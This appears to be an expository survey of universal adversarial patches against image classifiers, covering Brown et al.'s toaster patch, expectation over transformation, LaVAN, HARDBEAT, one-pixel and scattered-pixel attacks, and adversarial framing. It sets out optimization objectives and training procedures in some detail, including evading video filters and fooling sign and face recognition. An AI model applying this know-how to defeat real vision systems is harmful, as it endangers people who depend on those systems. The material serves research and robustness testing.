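# Universal adversarial patches against image classifiers

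## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and universal patches

A universal adversarial patch is a small image, computed in advance, that makes an image classifier misclassify almost any picture containing it. In the best-known example, from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the neural network VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and left the banana in place, VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was not designed for that particular scene, and anyone with a colour printer could use it in another.

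Patches interest security researchers because an attacker can use one without access to the image file. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) changed the predictions of a strong classifier with squares that covered about 2% of the picture and left the main object visible. It is not obvious why the other 98% has so little effect on the prediction, and any explanation has to begin with how a classifier turns pixels into a label.

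### From pixels to one label

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Most networks in the patch literature learned their classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard version, which has 1,000 object categories. Each photograph has one correct label, even if it shows several objects, so a network trained on this data learns to rank a single class first.

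*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a typical image classifier. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the picture consists of 150,528 numbers.

The first layer is convolutional, meaning it applies the same few filters across the whole picture. A filter is a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. ResNet-50 starts with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time and produce a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. A grid like this is called a feature map, and the list of numbers at one position is called a feature vector.

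Later layers do the same to the feature map before them. The grid shrinks to 56 by 56 positions, then 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7, while the feature vectors grow to 2,048 numbers. Each of the final 49 vectors still corresponds to a region of the picture, though that region is much larger than the 32-by-32-pixel square that an even division would give it.

Global average pooling then averages the 49 vectors into one. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed this step, partly because it "sums out the spatial information" and so makes the output less sensitive to an object's position. As a result, the averaged vector doesn't show where a strong feature came from, or whether it came from one place or many. Some classifiers, such as VGG16, the network used in the banana photograph, instead pass the whole last feature map to layers with a separate weight for every position.

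From the averaged vector ResNet-50 computes one raw score per class, the logit. For class k it multiplies the 2,048 numbers by 2,048 weights that belong to that class and adds up the products. The softmax function turns the 1,000 logits z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one class's probability lowers the total for the others. A class whose logit is 10 higher than each of the other 999 gets a probability of about 96%. An attacker who wants the label "toaster" therefore does not need to remove the evidence for "banana". If the toaster logit rises far enough, the probability of "banana" falls to almost nothing even if the banana logit stays the same.

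### Small changes to every pixel

Patches came out of earlier work on much less visible attacks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. For the networks and pictures they studied, they always found such a change that was hard to see. They got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 for pixel values between 0 and 1. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

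Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends on the change's direction, meaning which pixel values go up and which go down, and not only on its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes that had a standard deviation of about 0.06 with random noise that had a standard deviation of 1. The noise made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. It labeled none correctly after the adversarial changes.

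Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced this to many small changes adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size a, then shifting every input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by ε·a·n. Larger pictures have more inputs, so the total effect can be large even when each shift is small. With 150,528 inputs, shifting each by one brightness level out of 255 moves the score as far as changing about 590 inputs of average weight from zero to full brightness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same method to work, and offered the success of the resulting attack as evidence.

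The attack needs a gradient, the list of rates at which the network's error changes as each number changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Written out, with L for the error (the loss), y for the correct label and sign for a function that keeps only plus or minus, the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single step:

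x̂ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack may change each pixel value by at most ε. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any value past the limit back to it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test of a network's robustness. PGD can be slow, since an accurate estimate of robustness may take thousands of steps, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). To make the network predict a particular wrong class, the attacker takes gradient steps that increase that class's log-probability, under the same limit.

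All of these attacks compute a separate change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v, within a size limit, that changes the label of most natural images when added to them. Their algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever adding v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that moves the altered image into another class, adds that to v, and shrinks v back inside the limit. It repeats these passes through the set until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

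Perturbations fitted to 10,000 training images, and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. Even with 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the method changed more than 30% of the labels on the network GoogLeNet. The networks mostly assigned the altered images to a few "dominant" classes, which the algorithm happened to find and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not choose.

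By 2016 it was clear that an attack did not have to be tailored to a particular image. But a universal perturbation still changes every pixel, so it is hard to use without editing the image file. To apply one in the physical world, an attacker would have to lay a faint pattern over everything in the camera's view and keep it aligned with the pixel grid.

### Large changes in a small region

A patch turns the restriction around. It may change its pixels to any colour at all, but it must leave the rest of the picture alone. The usual formula for a patched image is:

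x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original picture and x' is the picture that the classifier receives. The mask m is a grid of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The patch p contains the new pixel values. It also fills a whole grid so that the sizes match, but its values outside the mask have no effect. The dots stand for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula gives x' = x where m is 0 and x' = p where m is 1, so the patch completely replaces the pixels it covers. In x + r and x + v, the original picture always remains visible. Shifting m and p together moves the patch.

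Mądry and colleagues describe an attack by the set of changes it allows. In those terms a patch is a different set, and not obviously a weaker one. On a 224 by 224 picture, a universal perturbation that may shift each of 150,528 values by up to 10 levels can change the picture by at most 1.5 million levels in total. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used patches of 50 by 50 pixels on pictures of that size, which gives a coverage (the patch's area as a percentage of the image's) of 5%. Such a patch controls only 7,500 values but may shift each by up to 255 levels, so its maximum total change is 1.9 million levels. This comparison is crude because it ignores how a network combines its inputs, but it suggests that confining an attack to a twentieth of the picture need not weaken it.

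The terms for kinds of attack come from earlier work and are used somewhat loosely. A patch is universal if an attacker computes it once and it then works on many images that were not used to compute it. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) extends "universal" to cover independence from the model as well. The more common usage, as in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), reserves the term for independence from the image. Success on a network that the attacker did not use is called transferability.

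A targeted attack aims at one wrong class of the attacker's choosing, such as "toaster". An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker has neither. The term "black-box" covers different situations. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit inputs and read the outputs, whereas Brown and colleagues fitted a patch to four networks and tested it on a fifth that they had not used to make it. Access to the model can greatly affect how well a patch works. Pintor and colleagues fitted ten targeted patches to three networks at once. SqueezeNet, one of the three, assigned the target class to 61% of the patched images, but MobileNet, which was not among them, did so for only 1.7%.

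### Two ways to count success

Despite that 1.7% figure, the patches lowered MobileNet's accuracy from 74% to 54%. Papers on patches report success in two main ways, and the same experiment can look successful by one measure but not the other.

The target success rate is the share of patched images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The misclassification rate is the share of patched images, among those the classifier had right before, that now receive any wrong class. Imagine ten photographs, none of which shows a toaster, and a patch that targets "toaster":

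| Photograph shows | Label without the patch | Label with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| banana | banana | toaster |
| minivan | minivan | toaster |
| daisy | daisy | toaster |
| gong | gong | toaster |
| volcano | volcano | lampshade |
| starfish | starfish | teapot |
| jellyfish | jellyfish | jellyfish |
| hummingbird | hummingbird | hummingbird |
| mitten | sock | toaster |
| hatchet | hammer | hammer |

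The classifier labels five of the ten patched photographs "toaster", so the target success rate is 50%. The misclassification rate excludes the mitten and the hatchet, which the classifier had wrong before the patch was added. It now mislabels six of the remaining eight, so the misclassification rate is 75%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the fooling ratio, which is the share of all images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. Seven of the ten labels change here, so the fooling ratio is 70%.

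If the five photographs classified as "toaster" in the last column had been given other wrong classes instead, the target success rate would be zero, but the misclassification rate would still be 75%. Pintor and colleagues found something similar when they tested their patches on a real network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations. Only 0.3% of the patched images received the target class, which on its own would suggest that the network was immune. Yet its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 48.6%, so at least 24% of the images it had classified correctly before were now wrong.

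The misclassification rate includes errors that occur only because the patch hides part of the image. Pintor and colleagues therefore tested random patches as a control, and a misclassification rate means little without such a comparison. The control matters less for target success, because a random patch will seldom produce the one class in a thousand that the attacker picked.

Some papers count an attack as successful only if the classifier's confidence meets a threshold. This can change the reported success rate more than the choice between counting any misclassification and counting only the target class. Karmon and colleagues pasted their universal patches, in displayable colours, onto 100 unseen images. The classifier no longer gave the original class in 78.9% of the trials and gave the target class in 74.1%, but it gave the target class with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%.

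## The 2017 adversarial patch and how it is optimized

Researchers had fooled classifiers with printed objects before the adversarial patch, but they made each object for one face or one sign. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone else. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer, pasted the frames onto them digitally, and used gradient descent to find one colouring that worked across all of them. At each step they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move a little on the face. Two other terms in the loss favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce. Results varied widely between wearers. One passed as the actress Milla Jovovich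 in 88% of the photographs, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%, even with larger frames.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did something similar with road signs. They photographed a sign from different distances and angles, added synthetic changes in cropping and brightness, and optimized black and white stickers across the resulting images. To place the stickers, they first computed a perturbation for the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places, and then put the stickers there. With the stickers on a real stop sign, a classifier for 17 kinds of US sign returned "Speed Limit 45" in all of the lab photographs and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had cropped each of these images by hand, however, and when they cropped more or less at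 random, the average rate fell to 70%.

Both attacks average over many photographs, but each uses photographs of only one face or one sign. Frames fitted to one person's face may not work on anyone else's, and the stickers have shapes and positions chosen for a particular sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) makes this point about the road-sign attack and proposes stickers that an attacker does not have to recompute for each sign. Brown and colleagues had gone further in 2017 by computing a patch without tying it to a particular face or sign. Their patch replaces part of any picture it is placed on.

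### Expectation over transformation

A reusable patch has to work at different angles and sizes, but ordinary adversarial examples often fail after a slight rotation or change of scale. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to address this, and Brown and colleagues then adapted the method.

The standard targeted attack maximizes log P(ŷ | x'), the log probability of the target class ŷ for the altered picture x'. EOT instead maximizes the average over a chosen range of transformations t:

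maximize E[log P(ŷ | t(x'))], subject to E[d(t(x'), t(x))] < ε

The symbol E stands for the average over random draws of t, and d measures how different two pictures look. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are endless combinations of angle, size and position. Athalye and colleagues therefore draw a few new random transformations at every gradient step and average their gradients. Each step is noisy, but over many steps the picture improves across the whole range of transformations.

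"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test of expectation over transformation (EOT) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. The transformations included scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifts, small changes in brightness and added noise. When each altered photograph was put through 1,000 new random transformations, Inception-v3 returned the target class in 96.4% of cases on average.

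Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the picture, and the method does not guarantee robustness outside that range. They also report from preliminary experiments that universal perturbations are not inherently robust to transformation, so an attacker who wants a perturbation to work on many images and at many angles has to optimize for both.

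### The objective

Brown and colleagues put the two requirements into one formula. The patch they look for is

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where x is a photograph from a training set, l is a random position and t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale. The operator A applies t to the patch p and pastes the result onto x at position l. P(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class for the finished picture. The best patch is the one with the highest average log probability over all three random choices.

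An attacker wants a high target success rate, but that rate is based on a count of labels. A tiny change to the patch usually changes no labels, so the count has no useful gradient. The target class's probability, P, does have a gradient, but it is extremely small when the class starts out very unlikely. By the softmax formula, the derivative of P with respect to the target logit is P(1 − P), which is about 0.001 when P is 0.001. The derivative of log P is 1 − P, or 0.999, so using the logarithm gives the optimization a strong signal from the start.

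The logarithm also puts most of the weight on pictures where the patch is failing. Raising the target probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log probability, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.7. But an increase to 0.01 probably doesn't change the label, so the objective can improve while the success rate stays the same.

Brown and colleagues did not publish a test that removes the three averages one at a time, so each one's contribution has to be inferred from the formula and from related attacks.

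Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal because it favours patterns that work against most backgrounds. A patch optimized on a single photograph could depend on details of that scene, such as a shiny object that already raises the "toaster" logit a little, and might fail on another photograph. The set of photographs can apparently be small. Pintor and colleagues fitted each of their patches to 20 photographs, each from a different class and none from the target class, and went through the set 5,000 times.

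Without the average over positions, the attacker might have to put the patch exactly where it was during training. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, which should help a patch work in new places, but VGG16's later layers have separate weights for each position, and a patch trained in one spot could come to depend on them. A 50-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel square image in 30,625 positions, so random sampling is the only practical way to cover them.

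Averaging over scales and rotations does for the patch what EOT does for a whole picture. Brown and colleagues do not give the ranges they used. To mimic the original set-up, Pintor and colleagues limited rotation to 22.5 degrees either way and kept the size fixed.

Brown and colleagues dropped EOT's limit on how far the picture may depart from the original. In the basic version of the attack, the patch can take any colours, which is why it looks so conspicuous. The attacker can also choose where to put the finished patch, and Brown and colleagues suggest an inconspicuous spot in the background.

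### Why gradients reach the patch

To improve the patch, the attacker needs to know how each of its pixels affects the target probability. The classifier's own gradient gives this only for the pixels of the finished picture, so the attacker also has to differentiate through the pasting. In the notation used earlier for a patched image, the operator A amounts to

x' = t(m·p) + (1 − t(m))·x

The transformation t moves the patch p and its mask m together. The first term is the transformed patch, and the second is the photograph with a hole of the same shape.

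The gradient can be computed through rotation and shrinking because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels of the original. Suppose a pixel in the picture falls halfway between two patch pixels, so its value is half of one plus half of the other. If raising the picture pixel by one unit would raise the log probability by 0.02, then raising either patch pixel by one unit would raise it by 0.01 through that picture pixel. A patch pixel usually contributes to several picture pixels, and its gradient is the sum of its effects through all of them.

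Athalye and colleagues write this kind of transformation as Mx + b, where M is a matrix of weights, x is the pattern and b is a constant. For a patch, b is the photograph with a hole where the patch goes. Once the program has sampled a position, a scale and an angle, M and b are fixed, and the derivative with respect to the pattern is M. The program uses this derivative to recolour the patch, but it doesn't compute a gradient for the position or the angle, so it doesn't work out where the patch would be more effective.

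### One training step

The script *craft_attack_patch.py* shows the procedure in working code. It attacks classifiers of skin photographs, but its comments still mention ImageNet and toasters. The patch starts out as a uniform grey, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of eight photographs.
2. For each photograph, draw a scale between 0.1 and 1, a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, and a position that keeps the patch inside the picture.
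3. Transform the patch and its circular mask accordingly, and paste the patch onto the photograph.
4. Run the classifier on the eight patched photographs and read off the log probability of the target class for each.
5. Differentiate the average of these log probabilities with respect to the patch's pixels.
6. Change the pixels by a small multiple of the gradient, in the direction that raises the average.

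As in the earlier attacks, the network's weights stay the same throughout. The next step starts with new photographs and new random draws.

In this code, scale is the patch's diameter as a fraction of the picture's width, not the share of the picture it covers. A round patch at scale 0.5 covers about 20% of the picture, and one at scale 0.1 covers less than 1%.

The attack takes few steps compared with neural network training. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing classifiers, implements the Brown attack in its *art.attacks.evasion* module. By default, this implementation runs 500 iterations on batches of 16 images, with the same ranges of scale and rotation as the script.

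### Several networks at once

A patch fitted to one network may depend on quirks that other networks don't share, so Brown and colleagues also optimized single patches against several networks jointly. Their paper does not give the formula, but Pintor and colleagues, who built on the method, add up the losses of all the networks. The program by Pintor and colleagues pastes the patch onto a photograph, computes the gradient through each network in turn, and adds the gradients before updating the patch.

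Because the losses are negative log probabilities, this sum heavily penalizes a patch that fails on even one network. A patch with a target probability of 0.9 on four networks and 0.0001 on a fifth has log probabilities that add up to about −9.6. A patch with a probability of 0.3 on all five gets about −6.0, which is better, and 0.3 may well be enough to rank the target class first among 1,000. The joint objective favours patterns that work moderately well on every network over patterns that work perfectly on most but fail on one.

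Such patterns are meant to work on networks outside the ensemble too, so that an attacker does not need the weights of the network under attack. They do so only to a degree, as the low success of Pintor and colleagues' patches on MobileNet showed. But on networks outside their ensemble, the target class reached the top five or ten much more often than it came first, so the patches still pushed those networks toward the target class. Pintor and colleagues optimized patches of a fixed size on three fairly old networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). A larger patch or a more varied ensemble might have done better.

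### Disguised patches

An unconstrained patch is easy for a person to notice. Brown and colleagues considered two ways of making it look like something harmless. One is to start from an ordinary image and add a limit to the objective:

‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε

No colour value in the patch may then differ from the starting image by ε or more. Earlier attacks on whole pictures used the same limit, but here it applies only inside the patch and is measured against an image the attacker chooses.

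In their experiments they used a softer method. They chose a tie-dye pattern and penalized the patch for its L2 distance from that pattern, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The skin-photograph script has an option of this kind, and its loss has the form

loss = −(average log probability of the target) + α·½‖p − d‖²

where d is the disguise and α sets how much the resemblance counts. Unlike the hard limit, the penalty lets a few pixels depart a long way from the disguise if they are valuable enough to the attack. A larger α gives a more convincing disguise and leaves less freedom to raise the target probability.

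Brown and colleagues also applied a mask in the shape of a peace sign during training, which let the optimizer adapt the remaining pixels to that shape. Cutting a peace sign out of a finished patch might remove the parts that most influence the classifier.

The disguised patches kept much of their ability to fool the classifiers. Brown and colleagues argue that a disguise doesn't have to be perfect, since many systems run without a person checking each input, and someone who does notice the patch may take it for art.

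### The digital experiment

Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as the target class and used five networks trained on ImageNet: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared three ways of making a patch. In the single-model condition, they fitted a patch to one network and tested it on that network. In the ensemble condition, they fitted one patch to all five networks and averaged its success across them. Both are white-box attacks. In the black-box condition, they fitted a patch to four networks and tested it on the fifth.

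"Adversarial Patch" used a pasted picture of a real toaster as a control, because a classifier might reasonably answer "toaster" when an image contains one, even a small one off to one side. If the patch had done no better than this picture, the experiment would have shown only that classifiers sometimes name the pasted object.

For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random positions onto 400 randomly chosen test images and recorded the target success rate. They published the results as curves of success against patch size, without a table of values. The optimized patches were far more effective than the real toaster, which they attribute to the patch being more "salient" to the network than a real object. The black-box patch also worked, though it had to cover considerably more of the picture than attacks made for a single image.

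With 400 images, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to show the large gap between the patches and the toaster, but small differences between two curves could be due to chance.

The black-box condition is also less strict than its name suggests. All five networks learned the same 1,000 classes from the same collection of photographs, and VGG16 and VGG19 differ mainly in their number of layers. The paper does not identify the held-out network. If it was one of the VGG networks, the attackers had already optimized the patch against a very similar network. The experiment shows that a patch can transfer to a network whose weights the attacker never used, but it is weaker evidence about classifiers with different training data or classes. It also covers only one target class, and others might be easier or harder to produce.

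### Attacks that need only the label

Even in the black-box condition, Brown and colleagues needed gradients from the four networks they had access to. Later attacks used no gradients, relying at first on the classifier's confidence scores. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) presented HARDBEAT, which needs only the predicted label.

With so little information, it is hard to tell whether a change improved the patch, because most small changes don't alter any label. HARDBEAT begins by trying random patterns in random positions on a set of images, and keeps the combination that produces the target label most often. It then fixes the position and changes only the pattern. Patterns with extreme colour values were better starting points than moderate ones.

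The program then estimates a gradient by trial and error. It makes many small random changes to the pattern and queries the classifier with each version. It weights each change +1 if the classifier returns the target label and −1 otherwise. The weighted average of the changes gives a direction in which the target label probably becomes more common. The directions for different images would often cancel out if every image counted equally, so HARDBEAT gives more weight to images on which the patch has recently improved and less to those on which it already works. For patches meant to turn cats into dogs, this raised the success rate from 20.9% to 80.1%.

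HARDBEAT also keeps a record of earlier patterns. The search can easily get stuck at a pattern that no small change improves, so it sometimes goes back to one of the four best patterns so far or blends a good pattern with a similar one.

In most of their tests, Tao and colleagues gave HARDBEAT 100 images and 50,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they made a separate patch for each of the 90 combinations of original and target class. Each patch was 7 by 7 pixels, or 4.79% of the picture. Against a ResNet-18, 25 of the patches had a target success rate above 50%, including seven above 90%. Tao and colleagues also adapted three earlier label-only attacks for patches, and the best of these got seven patches above 50% and none above 90%. But 30 of HARDBEAT's 90 patches succeeded no more than 10% of the time. The lack of gradients is only part of the reason, since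 a white-box attack also had limited success on the combinations where HARDBEAT did worst.

These patches are universal in a narrower sense than the toaster patch. Each is meant for one position in pictures of one original class, whereas Brown and colleagues optimized the toaster patch for any position in any picture.

Tao and colleagues also tried HARDBEAT on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, with only ten images and 240 queries per attack. The average success rate over ten class combinations was 74% on each service. They had trained the classifiers themselves, using the services' tools and a public set of digit images, and nobody else was using these classifiers.

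## Localized visible noise and other small-region attacks of the time

Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that an attacker could print and carry into a scene. Karmon and colleagues soon followed with a similar attack, LaVAN (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise"), but their aim was to find the blind spots of a good image classifier, not to build a physical attack. They tested whether a small pattern in a corner, well away from the main object, could change the label. Because nobody had to print the pattern, they could leave rotation and scaling out of the training, and in some experiments they allowed pixel values that no camera could produce.

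### The algorithm

The simplest version of LaVAN attacks one photograph, with one target class and one fixed position. It uses the same mask formula as other patches but a different loss. Brown and colleagues raised the log probability of the target class, while Karmon and colleagues maximize a difference between two logits:

z_target(x') − z_source(x')

The source class is the classifier's original answer. The program

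1. sets the noise to zero,
2. runs the classifier on the patched picture,
3. computes the gradient of the target logit and the gradient of the logit it has to beat,
4. changes the noise by a small multiple of the first gradient minus the second, and
5. repeats from step 2 until the target class has a probability of at least 90%, or gives up after 10,000 rounds.

The published pseudocode subtracts the combined gradient in step 4, which would lower the target logit, so this is presumably a sign error. The paper is also unclear about which logit the target must exceed. The formula uses the source class, but the pseudocode and the text refer to the class with the highest score. If that included the target, the two gradients would cancel once the target scored highest, and its probability might never reach 90%. The sensible reading is the highest-scoring class other than the target. This reading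 also covers the case where a third class overtakes both, which the formula ignores.

Karmon and colleagues use logits because the softmax function ties all the probabilities together, whereas logits keep the classes separate, and they report that this speeds up convergence. The gradient of the log probability shows where the two losses differ:

∇log P(target) = ∇z_target − (P(1)·∇z₁ + … + P(1000)·∇z₁₀₀₀)

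At the start of an attack the source class has nearly all the probability, so the bracket is close to ∇z_source and the two losses push the pixels in almost the same direction. The log-probability gradient then shrinks as the target gains probability. When the target has a probability of 0.9 and the source has the other 0.1, the gradient is only a tenth of ∇z_target − ∇z_source. LaVAN's gradient has no such factor, so it is not scaled down before the stopping rule ends the attack.

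### Network-domain and image-domain noise

Before a photograph reaches a classifier, software usually rescales its pixel values, for example by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. The rescaled values of a real photograph always fall within a certain range. Network-domain noise can fall outside this range, so a pixel may correspond to a brightness several times that of white. Image-domain noise stays within the range, and an attacker can save it as an ordinary image file.

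Network-domain noise helps explain how the network behaves, but only someone who can write directly into the network's input could use it, so a security assessment should use the image-domain results.

A more recent experiment suggests why freedom over pixel values helps so much when the area is small. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confined ordinary small-change attacks on Inception-v3 to a central region of each picture. Projected gradient descent, which caps the change to each pixel, succeeded on every picture when it could alter all the pixels, but on only 36% when it could alter a quarter of them. The Carlini–Wagner attack penalizes large changes without capping them, and its success rate fell much less, from 82% to 72%. The test used only 50 pictures from nine classes, so the figures are imprecise, but the two attacks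 differed widely at the smallest size.

### From one picture to many

Karmon and colleagues tested LaVAN on Inception-v3 with a 42 by 42 pixel patch, which covered 2% of each 299 by 299 pixel image. For the single-image attack, they used network-domain noise and drew random combinations of image, target class and position near a corner.

They then made universal patches for 14 target classes. As with the toaster patch, each training step used a random position and a random photograph, here from a set of 100. Training stopped once the target class reached 90% probability in 30 consecutive steps. To test the patches, they placed each one in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs not used in training.

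| Attack | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Target class ranked first | Any class other than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture, network domain | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, network domain | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, image domain | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The paper is inconsistent about the number of single-picture trials. It first describes 100 combinations, then gives the 79% as a share of 110, and later mentions success in "75 out of 100". The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because a rate of 79% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points with either 100 or 110 trials.

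Universal patches, which have to work on many pictures, put the target class first almost as often as noise fitted to a single picture (89% of cases against 91%). They did much worse on confidence, but the two confidence figures aren't comparable, because the single-picture attack is tested on the same picture it is optimized on and stops as soon as it reaches 90% confidence. The corner may also have been an unfavourable place for the universal patches, which reached 90% confidence more often in tests across other positions.

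The single-picture noise was also fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved it by one pixel, the classifier went back to the original class with high confidence. The noise also failed on another photograph unless they copied a border of the first photograph with it. It apparently worked only in combination with the pixels around it. Universal training prevents this dependence.

Restricting the noise to displayable colours reduced the attack's success more than making it universal did. The restriction lowered the target success rate from 89% to 74.1%, and in about a fifth of cases the classifier's prediction did not change, which never happened with network-domain noise.

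*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a fairer estimate of how much universality reduces a patch's effectiveness, because it tested universal and single-image patches on the same network. It made patches by random search, using only the classifier's scores. Each step of the search randomly changes the patch or its position and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Against a VGG network, targeted patches of 40 by 40 pixels, each fitted to one image, succeeded 72.7% of the time. Universal patches needed 50 by 50 pixels, roughly 56% more area, to reach a similar rate of 70.8%. Part of that difference is due to position, since the search optimized the location of each single-image patch, while the universal patches were placed at random.

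### A single pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel, chosen separately for each image. This is a much smaller area than LaVAN used.

Their attack uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions without needing gradients. Each candidate specifies the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 new ones in each round by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it does better, which in a targeted attack means the classifier gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 rounds. On small images, it needed between 12,400 and 20,000 runs of the classifier on average, depending on the network.

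In the best-known result, Su and colleagues changed the label of 64% to 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on the network, by altering one pixel. They used a Kaggle version of the dataset that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered copies, and they did not exclude pictures that the networks had already misclassified. On correctly classified pictures from the original CIFAR-10 test set, the rate was 23% to 35%, and it fell to 4% to 6% when the attack had to produce a chosen class.

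CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 by 32 picture, but only 0.002% of the 227 by 227 pictures that Su and colleagues used to attack AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Their attack on AlexNet changed the label of 16% of 150 pictures, and the winning wrong class had an average probability of only 23%. AlexNet was already a weak classifier, labeling 57% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

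*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of the attack and its variants. Most used small datasets and older convolutional networks, and there were hardly any standardized tests on vision transformers, a newer type of classifier. The attack works well on low-resolution pictures, but the search takes much more computation on larger ones. The one-pixel attack is therefore evidence that some pictures lie very close to a class boundary, but we learn little from it about how an attacker could control the label of an arbitrary photograph.

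### Scattered pixels

The results are very different when the attacker can change a few dozen pixels anywhere in the image. Croce and colleagues changed 50 separate pixels in 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs, again about 0.1% of the pixels, and chose them anew for each photograph. A VGG network then classified only 1.8% of the photographs correctly, and a ResNet-50 only 4.2%.

They also ran an untargeted attack with a compact square of 20 by 20 pixels, which changes eight times as many pixels as the attack with 50 scattered pixels. The square succeeded less often, on 87.8% of the photographs with VGG and 79.5% with ResNet, even though the program could choose the best position in each photograph. Both were black-box attacks limited to 10,000 queries per photograph, so better access to the network doesn't explain the difference. Scattered pixels seem to be more effective because the attacker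 can pick the most sensitive points, whereas a square has to include whatever lies between them. However, a compact patch is at least a plausible physical object, while nobody can stick 50 isolated pixels onto a real scene.

### A frame around the picture

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, also replaced the compact shape, using a thin coloured border around the picture that left its content untouched. Their example of an attacker is someone who uploads forbidden videos and wants to get past an automatic filter without spoiling them for viewers.

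The frame is universal. For the untargeted version, training puts the same frame around a batch of pictures and changes its colours to lower the log probability of each picture's correct class. A sigmoid function keeps the colours within the displayable range, so these are image-domain results. Training makes five passes through the ImageNet training set, which has over a million pictures, while LaVAN used only 100 pictures.

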